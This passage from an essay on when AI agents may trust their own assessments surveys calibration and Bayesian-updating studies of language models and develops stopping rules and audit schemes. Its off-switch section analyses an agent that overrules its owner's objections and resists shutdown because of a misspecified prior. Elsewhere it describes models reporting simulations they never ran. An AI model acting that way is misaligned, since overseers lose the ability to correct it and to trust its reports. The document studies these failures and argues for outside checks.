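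Without such measurements, it matters which policy is the default. Agolli requires evidence before giving the self-assessment a veto, but the example's figures seem to support giving it a veto unless there is evidence against doing so. An agent that keeps every warned conclusion loses 800 points if there is no useful signal, whereas an agent that drops them all forgoes only 50 points if there is one. Checking every warned conclusion before reporting it would not solve the problem if each check deducted 0.2 points, since 1,000 checks would deduct 200 points and find 100 well-founded conclusions worth 1 point each. If each check deducted less than 0.1 points, an agent with no useful signal should check them all.

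## What training and testing show about learned systems

Researchers can't measure how often real models misjudge themselves without a way to read the models' credences, and they disagree about whether language models have credences.

### Whether a language model has credences

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains that such a probability is not yet a credence, because credences apply to propositions, which are closer to whole sentences than to tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities of a sentence doesn't produce a credence either. "The component is faulty" and "the part is defective" can express the same proposition, but if one wording is much more common, a model trained on text will give the two sentences very different probabilities.

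Researchers therefore use substitutes. They offer a fixed set of answers and record the probability the model gives to each, or they ask the model to state its confidence in words. They also train *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the numbers inside the network as it processes text. These methods can give different results for the same model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked models' beliefs about hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's strategy. In early rounds, the beliefs recovered from internal states followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the models' stated beliefs did.

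*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examined models after further training meant to make their updates Bayesian. Because mistaken beliefs can lead to the same choices as correct ones, the study probed the models' internals, and it recovered priors and posteriors consistent with Bayes' rule. But a successful probe shows only that the network contains some information. As Agolli notes, a system may contain information that it never uses, or that its self-assessment cannot use.

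Before most of these experiments, Keeling and Street argued in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. They thought it plausible that models have credences but found the evidence inconclusive. They also warned that even if models do have credences, the attributions could be generally false because the methods used to measure credences may not track them.

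Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models are epistemic agents. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, in which true and false sentences come from the same distribution. On their view, a larger model fits the statistics of language more closely but gets no closer to forming beliefs about the world. Their description of sampling is accurate, but it would also fit a system that computed an exact posterior before choosing each token, so it can't settle whether the computation involves anything like belief. Marchal and colleagues set this question aside because a system can affect what people believe whether or not it has justified beliefs of its own.

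One can also ask whether attributing a credence to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three settings. Models judged whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. The researchers asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases per setting, including questions that called for a probability, a plain decision or a bet at stated odds. They then used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, and used that number to predict the other answers.

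For the most capable models, the predictions put the model's answers to two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Some weaker models seemed to have a consistent underlying estimate but to convert it badly into numbers, so a model might call an event 60% likely and still refuse a favourable bet on it. Stated probabilities measured the underlying estimate fairly well, especially in capable models.

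*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a stricter test of stated probabilities. If a model gives two groups of patients the same probability of disease but orders tests for only one group, and that group turns out to be ill more often, the model's decisions reflect information missing from the stated probability. That probability therefore can't be the credence the model acted on. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on their inferred estimates and found that capable models' decisions usually contained little information beyond those estimates.

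This is good evidence that "credence" is a useful description of some models, but it isn't evidence about whether those credences are accurate. The counter-inductive reasoner would pass the test, because anyone who knew its credence in a fault could predict its bets.

### One model, many conversations

Even if a model has credences, they may be specific to a conversation rather than fixed in the model's weights. Smolin and Wilder had models begin reasoning about a case, then ran several separate continuations from the same point. The estimates changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so the same model can have different credences in two conversations.

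Filbry and colleagues found that these differences often break the probability axioms. They asked three models about future events and checked three requirements: equivalent descriptions should get equal probabilities, the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives should add up to 1, and a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a rating of 95% or higher than one of 90% or higher. When each question had its own chat, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and requirement. When all the questions were in one chat, Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B broke a requirement in only one of 30 scenarios.

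A model that can see its earlier answers can choose later ones to fit them. That makes the set coherent, but if the first answer was badly wrong, the others will be too. The difference between the two conditions also matters for self-review, because an agent that checks its work in a fresh chat may be using different credences from those that produced the work. Its approval is then closer to a second opinion from a similar adviser than to the self-assessment Lewis described.

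### What next-token training rewards

Most of a language model's early training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. If token i follows a certain context in a share qᵢ of the training data, and the model gives it probability pᵢ, the average penalty in that context is

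−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is zero when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data and positive otherwise. If "faulty" follows some phrase 70% of the time and "sound" follows it 30% of the time, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.611, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.765.

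The penalties for a document add up to −ln of the probability the model gives it, because that probability is the product of the model's next-token probabilities. A model that reached the minimum in every context would therefore respond to a text like a conditionaliser whose prior is the distribution of documents in the training data.

The argument resembles Greaves and Wallace's, but the weights come from the data instead of the agent's own credences. Training can therefore correct a model that is confidently wrong about which word comes next, whereas calculating expected accuracy from the model's own credences would have supported its confidence. Training provides an external check, but for several reasons it isn't enough to justify self-trust.

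Real networks don't reach the minimum average loss, and the average can hide large errors in rare contexts. If a phrase accounts for one prediction in a million, assigning a probability of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.7 after it raises the average penalty by only 0.00000015. Contexts absent from the data have no effect on the average. The model's behaviour in those contexts depends on how it generalises, much as the theorem for conditionalisation leaves open how to respond to evidence with prior credence 0.

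The training text may also be false. If 60% of the manuals in it give a test's false-alarm rate as 10% and the rest give it as 50%, a perfectly trained model will continue "the false-alarm rate is" with "10%" six times out of ten, even if the true rate is 50%. Here Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that a better fit to language needn't bring a model closer to the facts.

### Rewards for right answers

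Developers usually train a model further after this first stage, and the later training can weaken whatever calibration the first produced. One common kind rewards a model for correct answers. Imagine that it earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that a component has tested positive, so the probability of a fault is 0.774. If the model answers "faulty" with probability a, its expected reward is

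0.774a + 0.226(1 − a)

which is highest when a = 1. Training pushes the model towards always answering "faulty", so the probability of its answer no longer indicates how likely a fault is. If the model also states a confidence, the reward ignores it, and the model loses nothing by claiming to be certain.

Developers can remove that incentive by subtracting a Brier penalty for the stated confidence c. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward becomes

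p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)²

The model now maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence of p. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be correct. With p = 0.774, the model receives an average reward of 0.599 if it states its confidence honestly and 0.548 if it claims certainty.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The reward for correctness removes that incentive, but it wouldn't if the penalty were logarithmic with the same weight. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would then earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate error. Strict propriety makes an honest confidence optimal for a given answer, but it doesn't ensure that the model has a reason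 to choose a good answer.

### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used token probabilities to measure how models update their beliefs. In one example, they gave models a sentence about a speaker's favourite author that could end with either of two names, and recorded how the names' relative probability changed when they added a remark about the speaker's tastes. They separately measured the probability the models assigned to that remark after each name, which determines the change that Bayes' rule requires.

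Across 6,460 comparisons, larger models did better. In the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, with about 15 billion weights, the observed and required changes had a correlation of 0.74 and went in the same direction 76% of the time. But the observed changes were too small in every model. In this Qwen model, the slope of observed against required changes in log odds was 0.48.

In the component test, a positive result is eight times as likely from a faulty component as from a sound one, so the odds of a fault should rise eightfold. With a slope of 0.48, they would rise by a factor of only about 2.7, and the credence would go from 0.3 to 0.54 instead of 0.774.

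Some of the shortfall may come from the method. A remark can be improbable because of its wording, and Imran and colleagues found a lower slope for less probable remarks. The models they tested were all small by current standards and had been through only the first stage of training.

Filbry and colleagues' newer models could compute posteriors almost exactly when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, their errors hurt their performance when they had to use their own updated beliefs to choose experiments to identify a protein, or questions to identify an animal. By the end, they gave the correct answer at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments or questions.

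In the protein task, the researchers supplied all the figures, so a correct posterior shows that a model can do the calculation, but not that it would have supplied the right figures itself. In the animal game, the researchers took the likelihoods from the model's own judgements, so a model with false beliefs about animals could still get a perfect score. *BASIL* likewise compares a model's posterior with one calculated from the model's own estimates. The misspecified component agent would get a perfect score on such a test.

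### Predictable changes of mind

An agent that conditionalises expects its credences, on average, not to change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this property to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, without having to know the right answers. The models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, disputed opinions from an online forum and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A separate model read each step and estimated the first model's credence at that point. The Martingale Score is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in credence from the credence before it. A positive score means high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the researchers call "belief entrenchment".

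Of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions tested, 51 had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for disputed opinions. At a score of 0.1, a credence of 0.8 gains 0.06 more per reasoning step than a credence of 0.2. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall (0.072, against 0.075 with no instruction). But when two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

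*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of chemical or biological experiments, saw the results, then chose again. High credences tended to fall and low ones to rise, which indicates that the models overreacted to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones.

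Akke and colleagues also found a bias in the original score. If an agent's credence stays at 0.5 while an observer's readings of it vary randomly between 0.4 and 0.6, the reading after a 0.6 will probably be lower, so the agent appears to overreact. In a simulation of an ideal Bayesian agent with noisy readings, the original score was −0.035. Akke and colleagues corrected the bias by predicting the change between two readings from the reading before them, whose error is unrelated to theirs. The corrected score was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

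The models' overreaction remained after this correction. The bias doesn't seem to explain the positive scores in He et al. either, because it lowers scores. If the reader's errors at different steps were independent, the models in that study may have been more entrenched than their scores suggest.

There is another complication, which correcting the readings can't remove. The martingale property holds by the agent's own lights, and these studies average over cases that the world supplied. The component agent expects its credence in a fault to average 0.3 after the test. If half of sound components actually test positive, the average will be

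0.59 × 0.774 + 0.41 × 0.087 = 0.49

An agent can conditionalise perfectly even when an observer could predict that its credence will rise. A predictable change may therefore indicate a mistaken prior or a mistaken view of the evidence rather than a faulty updating rule. For example, an underconfident forecaster could have a positive Martingale Score simply because later evidence moved her credences towards the truth.

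That explanation fits He and colleagues' results poorly. Correcting underconfidence should have improved Brier scores, but in forecasting, the set-ups with larger scores had worse Brier scores. In Akke and colleagues' study, overconfidence in remembered chemistry might explain some of the overreaction. But the models also overreacted when the researchers removed the chemistry by replacing the chemical descriptions with unrelated words, such as types of car and animal.

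Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided this complication by having a model produce its own data. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers visible. The answers came from the model's own probabilities, so there could be no mismatch between the model and the source of its data. If those probabilities were credences in the options, they should have stayed constant on average. Instead, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers it had given independently removed most of the drift.

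This is a sharper test of coherence than the others, though it depends on how one interprets the numbers. "The first answer is B" and "the sixth answer is B" are different events, and a model can give them different probabilities without breaking any axiom. The drift is a problem only if each number is meant as the model's credence that B is *correct*. In 2024, Fabian Falck and others found similar violations in artificial tasks and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the failure is mostly temporary in ordinary question answering, although a steady average doesn't prove that the martingale property holds.

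Imran and colleagues' models moved their credences too little in response to evidence, while Akke and colleagues' models moved theirs too much, so the studies do not support a single correction for every model, such as moving credences further. Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched when they have strong prior opinions and no new data, and overreact when they receive data. The studies also used different models and different ways of reading credences, which may also explain the difference.

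### What models report about their own work

A model may be better at stating its credence than at describing how it reached that credence. In Filbry and colleagues' hardest protein task, models without access to code recognised that the posterior had no exact formula and that they needed a simulation, but some then reported the output of simulations they had never run. An agent that later relied on such a report would be making Roxanne's mistake with her fuel gauge, which it could avoid by checking whether any code had run.

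Akke and colleagues compared what models claimed about their strategy with what they did. The models mentioned exploring, meaning trying experiments unlike those already done, in 92% of their written reasoning. But stronger statements of this intention were not associated with more unusual choices. The models kept choosing experiments close to the ones listed in their context and avoided the regions about which the data were least informative.

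Akke and colleagues do not think the models were insincere. Telling the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty changed none of the measures of exploration, which suggests that they lacked an ability rather than a motive. A statistical tool that estimated uncertainty helped, and keeping the tool while removing the list of past experiments helped more. An agent's claim to have looked widely is therefore weak evidence that it has, and the experiments it chose are better evidence.

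### Records scored against the facts

Comparing an agent's predictions with outcomes can reveal poor accuracy that the agent's own estimate of its accuracy cannot. When a coherent agent gives a probability p to a yes-or-no event, it expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). This is never above 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to everything, so the agent can't expect to do worse than that. Its actual score can be much worse. In He and colleagues' forecasting experiments, a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to an average Brier score above 0.25 for models using step-by-step reasoning, which means their forecasts were less accurate on average than answering 0.5 every time.

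Every coherent agent is immodest under a strictly proper measure, so immodesty could not have revealed this. The outcomes of the forecasting questions did not depend on the models' credences, so the models could fail. That possibility also makes a good record informative, because an agent with poor credences would probably not have achieved one.

Akke and colleagues compared language models' choices with those of standard statistical methods on seven sets of real measurements. The language models did significantly better than the best statistical method on two of the seven, but no configuration reliably beat the average statistical method overall. Knowing the chemistry helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, though the margin of error included no benefit.

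The record also showed that in one task, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal in a catalyst) that gave the best results, with or without reasoning or tools. A model that predicts a ligand will perform badly has no reason to choose it, so it never gets the result that would correct the prediction. The researchers could see the mistake because they already had measurements for nearly every combination.

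Such a record is useful only if the model did not already know the outcomes. He et al. used forecasting questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. Akke et al. dropped an eighth dataset, on perovskite crystals, from their main comparison because the models showed strong signs of having memorised it. A high score on that dataset could have come from recalling published results rather than using the new data.

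## Whether an agent may close an inquiry on its own assessment

The models that kept avoiding the best ligand were in effect deciding which evidence to gather, and an agent that closes an inquiry makes the same sort of decision. Immodesty can't justify that decision, because it is a comparison between responses to the same evidence. After one positive test, the component agent expects a credence of 0.774 in a fault to be more accurate than any other, but it can also expect the credence it would have after a second test to be more accurate still.

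In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) explains why these expectations don't conflict. Strict propriety compares the agent's credences with other particular credences. It doesn't cover a plan to run a test and then update, because that plan leads to a higher credence if the result is positive and a lower one if it is negative.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that conditionalises and maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. Graham Oddie proved a version for accuracy in 1997, assuming that the evidence will reveal which member of a partition is true and that the inaccuracy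 measure is strictly proper. Under these assumptions, the agent never expects to become less accurate by gathering the evidence and conditionalising on it, and it expects to become more accurate if it thinks some possible result would change its credences.

Oddie's result follows from the theorem for conditionalisation, since ignoring the evidence is one of the plans that conditionalising beats. With the Brier score, the expected benefit of a test equals the average squared change in the agent's credence. At 0.774, the component agent gives a second test a 0.642 chance of coming out positive, which would take its credence to 0.965. A negative result would take it to 0.432. The expected reduction in inaccuracy is therefore

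0.642 × (0.965 − 0.774)² + 0.358 × (0.432 − 0.774)² = 0.065

Squares can't be negative, so the agent can't expect to lose accuracy by testing.

The agent may still become less accurate, because true evidence can mislead. In Pettigrew's example, someone has credences of 0.1 in sun, 0.4 in wind and 0.5 in rain, and it is sunny. She learns, correctly, that it is either sunny or windy, and raises her credences to 0.2 in sun and 0.8 in wind. Her total Brier score worsens from 1.22 to 1.28, because most of the credence she took from rain went to wind. The theorem shows only that she expected the possible gains to outweigh losses like this one.

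In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without its presuppositions. These require that the evidence is free, that gathering it doesn't affect anything the decision depends on, and that the agent can tell what it has learned. A pressure test that sometimes cracks sound components violates the second condition. The unmarked clock violates the third. An agent that glimpses the clock is guaranteed to lose a bet on odd or even, so an agent facing that bet should pay not to look, even though the glimpse is free.

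When these conditions hold, an agent that is still uncertain has a reason to accept any evidence that might change its mind, if getting it takes no time or other resources. Any argument for stopping therefore has to include the time or other resources that getting more evidence would take.

### A stopping rule for the component agent

Suppose the agent treats the time or money each test takes as equivalent to a 0.01 increase in its Brier score, where a higher score means less accuracy. Pettigrew notes that an agent has to set an exchange rate like this before it can weigh accuracy against time or money. Suppose also that repeat tests are independent, so each comes out positive for 80% of faulty components and 10% of sound ones, whatever the earlier results were. If the agent looks one test ahead, it runs another test whenever it expects that test to lower its Brier score by more than 0.01.

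| Results so far | Credence in a fault | Expected inaccuracy now | Expected reduction from one more test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.101 | Test |
| One positive | 0.774 | 0.175 | 0.065 | Test |
| One negative | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.023 | Test |
| One of each | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.123 | Test |
| Two positives | 0.965 | 0.034 | 0.003 | Stop |
| Two negatives | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.002 | Stop |

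After two positive results, the agent therefore stops with a credence of 0.965.

An agent that looks only one test ahead can stop too soon by its own standards. Suppose that after two positives it plans to run a third test, a fourth only if the third is negative, and a fifth only if the fourth is also negative. Its expected inaccuracy plus the expected cost of the tests is 0.028, which is better than the 0.034 it expects if it stops. Most of the benefit comes from the unlikely case in which the later tests contradict the first two. The agent would miss this benefit even if it looked two tests ahead. Pettigrew compares such inquiries to a series of dental procedures, which can be worth starting even though some individual procedures make things worse. An agent should judge the first step partly by how likely it is to go on to the others.

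An agent that cares only about a practical decision may have less reason to continue. Suppose again that scrapping a component costs £60 and shipping a faulty one costs £100. After one positive result, a second test saves £6 on average, because a negative result would lead the agent to ship the component instead of scrapping it. After two positives, a third test by itself saves nothing, because even a negative result would leave the credence at 0.859 and the agent would still scrap the component. Pettigrew makes the general point that practical reasons for inquiry can run out, but until the agent is certain of the answer, there is always some possible evidence that it would expect to improve its accuracy.

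All these figures depend on the agent's belief that 10% of sound components test positive. If the true rate is 50%, the right credence after two positives is

0.3 × 0.8² / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.5²) = 0.52

An agent that knew this would expect a third test to reduce its inaccuracy by 0.025, so it would continue testing. The misspecified agent stops testing at a credence of 0.965. It expects a Brier score of 0.034 on these components, but its actual average is 0.44. The same wrong figure makes its credence too high and leads it to stop.

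Running more tests would not help. A positive result multiplies the agent's odds of a fault by 8, and a negative result multiplies them by 2/9, so one of each multiplies them by 16/9. If half of all tests on a sound component come out positive, the agent will usually become more confident of a fault the longer it tests. After 20 tests with ten positives, its credence in a fault will be 0.993. Before each test, Good's theorem correctly implied that the agent should *expect* to become more accurate.

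The tests may also not be independent. For example, a stain on the surface of a sound component may cause a positive result every time. If repeating the test always gives the same result, the second positive is not evidence, and the credence should stay at 0.774. An agent that pays for a second test and moves to 0.965 worsens its average score from 0.175 to 0.21.

### When a question counts as settled

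The stopping rule determines when to stop testing, but closing an inquiry also means no longer reconsidering the evidence one has. In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) distinguishes the state of inquiring from the activity. A detective who has gone home for the night can still be inquiring into a murder, because the question is still on her agenda and she would respond to anything relevant to it. Friedman argues that someone is in this state exactly when she is suspending judgement. On this account, the agent that stops testing at 0.965 because tests are expensive need not have closed the inquiry. The expense of a third test is a reason not to run it, but not a reason to ignore an engineer who says that the test often gives false alarms.

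McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, separates suspending judgement from inquiring. On his view, to suspend judgement is to put it off, and one can have good reason to do that even when the present evidence is fairly strong. In one of his examples, a patient has had several suspicious patches of skin that all proved harmless. She has reason to think the latest ones are harmless too, but also reason to wait before making up her mind, because a definitive test result will arrive in a few days. An agent could likewise keep its credence of 0.965 and mark its finding as provisional until somebody takes the component apart. The distinction is useful for design because a single "confidence" field could not record both the credence and the provisional status.

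Other accounts hold that inquiry should end with knowledge. Friedman defends an *Ignorance Norm*, under which one ought not to inquire into a question while knowing its answer. The norm explains why "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won" sounds so bad. On her view, the speaker is treating a closed question as open.

Double-checking seems to be a counterexample to the norm. In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard describes Riley, who solves an equation in an exam, gets *x* = 15, and uses the time left over to put 15 back into the equation. Woodard thinks Riley knows the answer throughout and is still rational to check, because some things beyond knowledge are worth having, such as certainty or a belief that will survive later misleading evidence. Friedman replies that the norm makes such inquiry inappropriate in one respect, so it could still be appropriate overall. She adds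 that without the norm it is hard to explain what is wrong with someone who knows that she knows the answer and keeps asking. Whether the time could be better spent seems to explain much of the difference. Riley has nothing else to do, whereas someone who checks the same lock for the tenth time is wasting time on a question whose answer will almost certainly not change.

Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, also defends checking what one knows, and he explains why a check must leave some of that knowledge out. Someone who wonders whether his best coffee scales still work can't check them against their own reading, just as Roxanne couldn't check her fuel gauge that way. He can use his second-best scales, although he trusts them less, because they might disagree with the best ones if those had broken. Weatherson follows Guido Melchior in holding that the purpose of checking is to be sensitive to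 error in this way. By that standard, the component agent's third test is a poor check on its 10% figure, since the agent would use that figure to interpret the result.

Whether the agent *knows* that the component is faulty depends on facts it can't see. If its figures are right and the component is faulty, perhaps it does know. If the false-alarm rate is really 50%, its evidence supports a credence of only 0.52, so it presumably doesn't know, even if the component is faulty. The agent would violate the Ignorance Norm by continuing to inquire in the first case but not in the second, although the two cases look the same to it.

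In *Hedging and the ignorance norm on inquiry*, Sapir and van Elswyk argue that one may inquire whenever one lacks knowledge, unless one justifiably believes that one knows. In a case they borrow from Friedman, an enemy has implanted false memories in Inspector Morse, who now believes that he committed the murder he is supposed to be solving. They say it would be improper for him to wonder who did it, because he has good reason to think he knows. This seems a fair account of how the situation looks to Morse, but as a rule for deciding when to stop, it would keep a misspecified agent from finding exactly the errors that its inquiry most needs to find. They also mention Dennis Whitcomb's norm that one may end an inquiry only with knowledge. Someone who ends an inquiry on a justified mistake breaks that norm but has an excuse, though the excuse will matter little to a customer who receives the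 wrong component.

Some philosophers would require the agent to reopen the question once it has a reason to doubt its own reasoning. Michele Palmira defends a version of this view, which Falbo discusses in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates $32 each while the other calculates $37. Palmira holds that each ought to double-check, and so can't go on treating the question as settled. Julia Staffel would have them replace their conclusions with *transitional* attitudes, which reflect where a person's reasoning stands before she has finished it. Falbo objects that no purely epistemic norm requires anyone to inquire. The friends may have to become less confident, but whether they should redo the calculation depends mainly on practical matters, such as whether five dollars is worth the trouble.

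The stopping calculation supports Falbo on this point. An agent that hears a credible warning about its test should lower its credence whatever a further test costs, but whether to run that further test depends on the cost. On her view, the agent can still have very strong practical reasons to check, as when it is about to scrap a thousand components.

Closing a question can also change how someone treats later evidence. In *Surprising Suspensions*, Willard-Kyle (2021) argues that a detective may do better to leave a question open even when she has enough evidence to know the answer, because once she closes it, confirmation bias may keep her from understanding the case better. A perfect conditionaliser avoids this problem because it responds to new evidence the same way however it has labelled the question. But a program that saves the word "faulty" and deletes the test results does have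 the problem, since it can no longer work out how much a new result should change its confidence.

### When the further evidence is a person's correction

An agent can often learn more by asking someone. AI researchers model this situation as an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when such a machine would leave the person able to switch it off.

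Suppose an agent is about to scrap a batch of old components. It has credence 0.9 that its owner wants this, in which case scrapping is worth 10 to her, and 0.1 that she needs the batch, in which case scrapping is worth −40. If the agent goes ahead, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If it proposes the action and lets her stop it, and she knows what she wants, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Deferring is worth 4 more because the agent learns from her decision whether she needs the batch before it acts. Evidence is worth having for the same reason when gathering it has no downside.

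The benefit of deferring depends on the agent's uncertainty. If the agent were certain that she wanted the batch scrapped, deferring would gain nothing, and would do harm if she sometimes pressed the switch by mistake. If asking a question reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5, even an uncertain agent will stop asking once its credence that she needs the batch falls below 0.5/40, or 1.25%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a machine has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what people want and treats their actions as evidence of what they want.

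The agent's assumptions determine how long that uncertainty lasts. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the machine's model of human preferences removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the owner is keeping the old batch as evidence for a warranty claim, but the agent's prior assigns zero probability to her needing it. When she tells the agent to stop, it can only conclude that she has made a mistake.

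One reply is to give the agent a richer prior that leaves room for wants its designers did not think of. This helps, but how much depends on the prior credence in those wants. Suppose the owner objects in 95% of the cases where she needs a batch and, by mistake, in 5% of those where she doesn't. If the agent's prior credence that she needs the batch is 5%, one objection raises it to 50%. Scrapping then has an expected value of −15, so the agent stops. If the prior credence is 1%, one objection raises it only to 16%, and the agent overrules her because it still expects scrapping to be worth about 2. A second, independent objection would raise the credence to 78% and stop the agent, if she had time to make one. If the prior credence is zero, no number of objections would stop it.

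A richer prior is therefore much safer than a narrow one, but designers also have to give the neglected possibility enough weight, and they may not know what it is. Carey recommended considering systems whose obedience doesn't require an entire prior to be right. Obedience could depend instead on one small module that people have verified, which would stop the agent when the owner objected, regardless of how likely the agent thought she was to be mistaken.

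### How models respond to missing information

To use a stopping rule, an agent must also notice what information it lacks. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested this in *QuestBench*, which gives language models problems with one necessary fact missing and asks them to pick the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school arithmetic, but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Some models that could solve the complete version of a problem failed to identify what was missing from the incomplete one. An agent with this weakness could fail to think of the test it needed, even if it estimated the value of the tests it did think of quite accurately.

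Sometimes no available evidence would settle a question, and the agent should say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models on average 24% worse at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science. Instructions that encouraged caution helped but did not remove the problem. One plausible explanation is that this training usually rewards a correct final answer but not recognising that a question has none.

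These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current models fail. They also measured whether a model recognises a gap in a short problem, whereas an agent on a long task has to keep checking for gaps as its evidence accumulates. It can also check for too long, as Filbry and colleagues' models did when they re-checked correct answers for thousands of tokens.

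### Outside checks on closed questions

The misspecified agent will not order the check it needs. At a credence of 0.965, it expects that taking the component apart would improve its Brier score by at most 0.034. If its stopping rule requires an expected improvement of at least 0.1 to justify dismantling a component, the agent will follow the rule correctly and never do it. Someone else has to decide that a certain share of closed questions will be reopened.

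Weatherson gives two reasons for fixed rules of this kind. First, a simple rule, such as always trying the door after locking it, can work better than deciding each time whether a check is worthwhile, since the person deciding may be wrong about what she knows. Second, random inspections are a valuable addition to regular ones, and they would stop being random if inspectors could skip the visits they thought unnecessary. In Weatherson's example, an inspector has to visit premises that he inspected and approved a few days earlier, even though he knows what he will find.

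The audit for the component agent could be quite small. Suppose engineers take apart 20 randomly chosen components that the agent closed as faulty after two positive tests. On average, fewer than one should be sound if the agent's figures are right, compared with between nine and ten if the false-alarm rate is 50%. The engineers could decide in advance to withdraw the agent's permission to stop after two positives if they find five or more sound components. They would then withdraw it wrongly in about one in 1,900 audits if the agent's figures are right, and miss the problem in about 1% of audits if the false-alarm rate is 50%.

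The engineers should choose the components at random, because the agent would probably pick the cases it was least sure of and learn little about its confident mistakes. They should also include components that the agent closed as sound, which this audit would not cover.

If taking components apart is too expensive, a different instrument can partly substitute, even if it is inaccurate. Suppose a second gauge reads positive for 70% of faulty components and 30% of sound ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's. Among 100 components that have tested positive twice, the agent expects about 69 to test positive on the new gauge. If the first test's false-alarm rate is 50%, only about 51 will. The agent could explain the earlier surprising number of positives by deciding that 70% of components were faulty, but that would raise the expected number here to 70 and make a result of 51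 more surprising. The agent might still blame the new gauge, so someone should first try it on components whose condition is known.

A second language model is a useful check only to the extent that its errors are independent in this way. A model that read the same faulty manual will also put the false-alarm rate at 10%, so its agreement will provide about as much evidence as repeating a test on a stained component.

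If the agent has a good record on such audits, people can reasonably let it close questions on its own assessment. The permission should specify which questions it covers and how confident the agent must be, and the required confidence should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The permission should lapse if anyone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools. A record on one supplier's components is also weak evidence about another's, and the agent may not notice that the supplier has changed, so the audits have to continue after people give the permission.
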